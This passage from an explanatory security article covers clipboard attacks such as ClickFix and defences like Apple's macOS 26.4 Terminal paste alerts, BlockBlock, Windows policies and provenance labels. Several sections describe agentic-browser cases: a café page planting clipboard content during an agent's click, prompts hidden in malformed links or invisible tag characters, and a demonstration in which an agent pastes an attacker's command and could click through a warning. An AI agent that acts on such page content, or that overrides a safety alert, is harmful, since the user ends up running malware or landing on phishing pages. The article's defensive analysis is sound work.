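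One step in Prismata could still be useful. It gives a model only the user's request, with no page content, and has it identify what kinds of material the task requires. A browser could use a model in the same way to decide whether the task requires copying. For a sandwich order, the browser would block the page's clipboard writes or send them to the agent's private clipboard. For a request to copy a tracking number, it would allow the copy. The café's page couldn't influence the decision, because the model never receives it. This would have stopped Pliny's link without preventing the copies a user asks for, although a model could misinterpret an ambiguous request.

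When the task does require copying, a tampered page could still supply the wrong text. INTACT's method of recording page changes could help detect this. Before a page's own scripts run, INTACT replaces the functions that create or change elements with versions that also record which script called them. The same technique could cover the clipboard functions, recording the copied text and the script responsible. Iqbal acknowledges that a page's script might tamper with recording code that runs inside the page, and suggests moving that code into the browser. The browser could then compare the copied text with the number visible on the page and warn the user if they differ.

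## What can stop the payload when it is pasted?

A check at the point of pasting can work whether the text came from a café's button, a ClickFix page or terminal output, whereas a defence at the point of writing has to cover every program that can put text on the clipboard. The check can also consider how the text is about to be used. A link or command does nothing while it is on the clipboard, but once pasted, it may be opened by an address bar or run by a terminal.

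In a terminal, the moment of pasting may be the last good opportunity to stop the payload. Wardle (2026) explains in *ClickFix* that Mac security tools can watch programs start, but that a shell runs pasted text line by line and handles some commands without starting a new program. By the time a tool sees anything suspicious, part of the payload may already have run. Watching the clipboard isn't a good alternative, because macOS has no supported way to notify other programs when the clipboard changes, so a tool would have to keep reading everything the user copies.

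The receiving program still has no record of what the user meant to paste. This is a bigger problem for an address bar than for a terminal, because some commands are suspicious no matter who copied them, while a link to a fake sign-in page looks much like any other link.

### Apple's Terminal warning

Apple released macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026 with a new warning for people who paste text into the Mac's built-in Terminal program. Apple didn't explain the warning until June, when its *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* described three alerts.

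| Alert | When it appears | Can the user continue? |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible malware, Paste blocked" | Someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes text from a website, chat agent, or messaging or email app | Yes, by clicking "Paste Anyway" |
| "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked" | macOS detects known malware in a pasted command | No |
| "Malicious Script Blocked" | macOS detects known malware in a script | Not from the alert, though Finder offers an override for some saved scripts |

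The first alert's name is misleading because the alert doesn't depend on the text's content. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* lists three conditions for it: the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days, the Mac has no common developer tools, and the text comes from one of a set of apps that includes popular browsers, Mail and messaging programs. The alert also stays off for the first 24 hours after the Mac is initially set up. acodega reports in *macOS Tahoe 26.4* that even "hello world" triggers the alert when the conditions hold.

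This is a sensible way to recognise ClickFix, because someone who never uses Terminal and suddenly pastes text into it from a web page may well be following a scammer's instructions.

acodega counts 74 apps on the list and adds that clicking "Paste Anyway" turns the alert off permanently. Apple doesn't mention this, but AppleInsider's *macOS 26.4 warning about potentially malicious terminal commands* had already relayed a user's report that the alert appeared only once. AppleInsider argued that a newcomer whom a scammer has led to Terminal should get it every time.

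The second alert comes from XProtect, Apple's built-in malware scanner. XProtect monitors the programs that a pasted command starts, checks the addresses they contact against Apple's Safe Browsing service, and looks for behaviour typical of known malware. It does this in any terminal program, and Apple lists no exemption for experienced users. Because XProtect checks a command as it runs, part of the command may run before it is stopped.

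### Commands that got through

Users soon found dangerous commands that produced no warning. In Leancrew's *Saving us from ourselves?* (2026), a blogger copied two commands from his own website in Safari and pasted them into Terminal. The first deleted a folder of test files. The second downloaded a text file and ran its contents, which deleted the folder again. He saw no warning either time and wondered whether there was any protection at all. AppleInsider couldn't reproduce the warning either, and Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* mentioned similar reports.

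Apple's conditions probably explain most of this. The blogger presumably used Terminal often enough to be exempt from the first alert, since he was worried that Apple would disrupt the way he normally worked. The second alert had nothing to match because a command that deletes a test folder is not known malware.

Apple may also have changed the rules after the release. In *Apple reveals why macOS might block your Terminal prompt*, Christoffel recalls that the alert originally seemed to appear for regular Terminal users too.

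Less than three weeks after the release, The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) reported that attackers had switched to Script Editor, the Mac program for writing and running scripts. The third alert covers such scripts only if they match known malware.

### If an agent planted the text

Suppose the café's button puts a command on the clipboard, and the user later pastes it into Terminal. If her agent runs in Safari or Chrome and she meets the other conditions, the first alert should appear even though neither she nor the agent saw the command, because the alert depends on which app the text came from. But neither Apple nor acodega names an agentic browser among the examples, so the alert may not cover text from one.

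The agent's user probably doesn't meet Apple's other conditions for the alert, though. People who paste into Terminal without a scammer's encouragement are usually programmers or administrators, and those conditions exclude most of them. The alert therefore protects much better against ClickFix than against text that an agent planted.

The alert's wording could mislead her too. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* quotes the full alert, which warns that scammers encourage people to paste text and that their instructions often come from websites, chat agents or phone calls. Nobody has encouraged her to paste anything, so she may decide the warning doesn't apply and click "Paste Anyway".

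XProtect's check is more useful here because it covers programmers, but it could miss a new payload that downloads from a new address.

In Rehberger's AI ClickFix demonstration, the agent pasted the command. On a Mac that met Apple's conditions, the alert would appear on the agent's screen, and the agent could click "Paste Anyway". If it typed the command instead, there would be no paste to check. Pliny's link would not trigger any of these alerts, because the user pastes it into an address bar.

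### Terminals that wait for the user

Many terminals and shells support bracketed paste, which lets the shell treat pasted text differently from typed text. The terminal sends an invisible marker before and after the pasted text. The shell treats line breaks between the markers as part of the text and waits for the user to press Enter, so the user can read the whole command before running it. The terminal has to remove any closing marker from the pasted text, or a payload could end the protected part early.

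Windows Terminal shows a warning when a user pastes multiple lines or more than 5 KiB of text. The size warning is mainly meant to keep an accidental paste from freezing the terminal. Both warnings are on by default, according to Microsoft's *Interaction settings in Windows Terminal*, but a short command on one line triggers neither. According to text/plain, the multi-line warning also helps only if the user has some idea that she might be under attack.

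When a user presses Command-V in one of several terminal programs, Wardle's free Mac tool, BlockBlock, pauses the terminal, displays the clipboard's contents and lets her choose whether to continue. If she clicks "Block", it clears the clipboard. The check applies to programmers too and doesn't depend on the source of the text, which makes it a better defence against agent-planted commands than Apple's first alert. But it misses pastes made with the mouse, and once the user has approved one paste, it can allow all later ones in the same Terminal session.

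### Windows and managed computers

Windows doesn't seem to have a built-in warning like Apple's that depends on which app the text came from. Companies can instead restrict where employees paste commands. An administrator can disable the Run dialog through Group Policy, which manages settings across many Windows computers. Microsoft also describes a narrower policy that keeps the dialog but stops it from launching Windows' own programs, such as the command-line tool PowerShell.

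Users can still run commands elsewhere under these policies, and text/plain lists Command Prompt, PowerShell and Task Manager as options. Attackers have already moved to some of them. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns ClickFix attacks targeting Windows Terminal to trick users* describes a February 2026 campaign that used Windows Terminal instead of Run. HotHardware's *ClickFix Malware Is Going Viral, Infecting PCs And Macs With CAPTCHA Prompts* describes one that had victims open PowerShell from another Windows menu.

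As a compromise, the security company Huntress sells a product that blocks the Run dialog only for people who never use it, according to *Huntress Managed ESPM Attack Reduction Disrupts ClickFix PowerShell Abuse* by Capstone Technologies Group, a Huntress reseller. Apple's 30-day condition is based on much the same idea.

Chapman, the SANS instructor, also told IT Brew that managed browsers, which a company's IT department controls, have settings to block a site's access to the clipboard. An administrator should check that the setting blocks writing as well as reading, because browsers already restrict reading much more tightly. Blocking writing would stop both Pliny's link and the silent copy in ClickFix, but it would also break ordinary copy buttons, so the company would need to exempt some sites.

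For Macs, Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar recommends restricting Terminal and scripting tools for employees who don't need them. He also suggests alerts when a browser launches a terminal.

A company can still limit the damage after someone runs the command. Microsoft's Defender Experts team saw users run such commands on thousands of devices a month in early 2025, even though the devices had security software. The team began collecting commands from the Run dialog's history and blocking the web addresses those commands contacted. Blocking an address stops the malware from downloading, but only once Microsoft has found that address.

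### Address bars and chat boxes

Browsers already restrict some pasted text. Around 2011, scammers persuaded Facebook users to paste code into the address bar, where it ran with access to their accounts. According to text/plain, browsers responded by stripping the "javascript:" prefix from text pasted there, because the prefix tells the browser to run the text as code. Users can still type the prefix themselves. Chromium and Firefox also block pasting into their developer tools by default.

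An agentic browser could apply the same principle to Jordà's malformed links. If pasted text begins like a web address but isn't a valid one, the browser could show an error instead of passing the text to an AI. Users would lose very little, since they could still use the chat box to ask about a broken link. This rule wouldn't stop a valid link that carries a prompt. The AI service would have to do that, for example by putting the prompt in the chat box and waiting for the user to send it.

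An ordinary phishing link needs a different check. Microsoft's SmartScreen can warn Edge users about known phishing sites, but a new site may not be on its list yet. Windows can already warn a user when she types her Windows password into a website, and TechRadar's *Windows 11 will now warn you when you copy and paste* describes a test version that also warns her when she pastes it. This could help if her company uses the same password for its sign-in page. But if the warning also appears on the genuine page, it won't help her tell that page from a fake one.

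Chat boxes could protect users from hidden instructions by removing tag characters from pasted text, except in flag emoji. Showing other invisible characters as visible symbols would be safer than removing them, since some languages need these characters.

Many programs can also paste text without its formatting, which prevents a link from being hidden behind different words in a document or email. Pasting this way doesn't remove invisible characters, and it makes no difference in a terminal or an address bar.

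### Recording where text came from

Many of these checks would work better with provenance, a record of where a piece of text came from and who wrote it. macOS already keeps some of this information. In *No Paste for You!*, Wardle (2026) found that macOS can give XProtect the text being pasted, the program it came from and the program receiving it. Apple reserves this information for its own software, so BlockBlock can't use it. According to a reader's comment on *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), Terminal needs a private permission from Apple to find out which app supplied a paste.

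This record would name Safari as the source whether the user copied the text herself or a page's script wrote it to the clipboard after an agent's click.

The blog text/plain suggests a clipboard version of "Mark of the Web", the label Windows has put on files from the internet since 2003. Browsers have attached source addresses to copied text since 2011, starting with Internet Explorer. A program receiving the paste could therefore use Windows to check whether the address belongs to an untrusted zone, and warn the user if it does.

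None of these records shows that an agent was involved. An agentic browser could record that, since it controls the agent's clicks. Suppose the user in the sandwich story pastes the link into her address bar, and the browser displays "Copied by your agent from the café's site an hour ago". She remembers copying the link from her company's page, so the message would give her a specific reason to stop, which a general warning about scammers wouldn't.

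In that example, the same browser writes and receives the text, so it could keep the record without changes to Windows or macOS. It would only have to check that nothing else had changed the clipboard since it wrote the text. Other programs could show the message only if they looked for the label and knew its format.

Malware on the computer could forge labels, and text may lose its label when it passes through a program that doesn't preserve it. A label that includes a page's full address could also expose private information to any program that receives the paste. But a warning needs only the name of the site, and Chromium already records only the name when a user drags text instead of copying it.

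### False alarms and habit

text/plain estimates that nothing bad is happening in 99.99% of pastes. That is an informal figure, but it shows why warnings are difficult to design. Suppose one paste in 10,000 is malicious, and a check recognises 90% of malicious pastes but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would produce about 111 false alarms for every attack it caught, and most users would soon click through without reading.

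Apple reduces false alarms by not showing the first alert to people who often use Terminal. This avoids disrupting their work, but they also don't get that alert when they paste something dangerous. Blocking paste in the Windows Run dialog would involve the same tradeoff. In the comments on Krebs on Security's *ClickFix* (2025), one reader saw no compelling reason for the dialog to accept pasted text, and another replied that removing this ability would "break my life".

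Genuine instructions also teach people to paste commands they can't read, and they look so much like scams that it is hard for a warning to work. Howard Oakley, who writes The Eclectic Light Company's column, blames search engines and AI assistants for often answering questions about Macs with a command to paste. In a later column, The Eclectic Light Company criticised Apple for telling administrators to copy and paste a nearly unintelligible command, much as a ClickFix page would.

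### What a user can do today

The most useful habit is to copy the text again just before pasting it. This replaces anything an agent has left on the clipboard, takes a few seconds and doesn't require the user to recognise an attack. It only helps if the source is trustworthy, since copying again from a tampered invoice would give the same false details. For a sign-in page, the user can open a bookmark instead of pasting the address.

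If she does paste a link, she should avoid "Paste and go" and read the website's name before pressing Enter. A password manager is a second check, because it normally won't offer her password on the wrong site. A passkey is better still, because it replaces the password with a key that works only on the genuine site. For a payment, she should compare the whole account number or wallet address, including the middle, with one she got directly from the recipient.

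Terminal users should leave paste warnings on and look at unfamiliar commands in a plain-text editor first. Mac users who don't get Apple's first alert can install BlockBlock. Everyone else can follow HotHardware's rule, which is basically never to do anything outside the browser at a website's request.

Someone who has already run a suspicious command should act quickly. UCLA Health, a hospital system in California, tells its staff to report the incident and reset the passwords for all accounts they used on that device. Resetting them from another device is safer, because malware on the first one could capture the new passwords.
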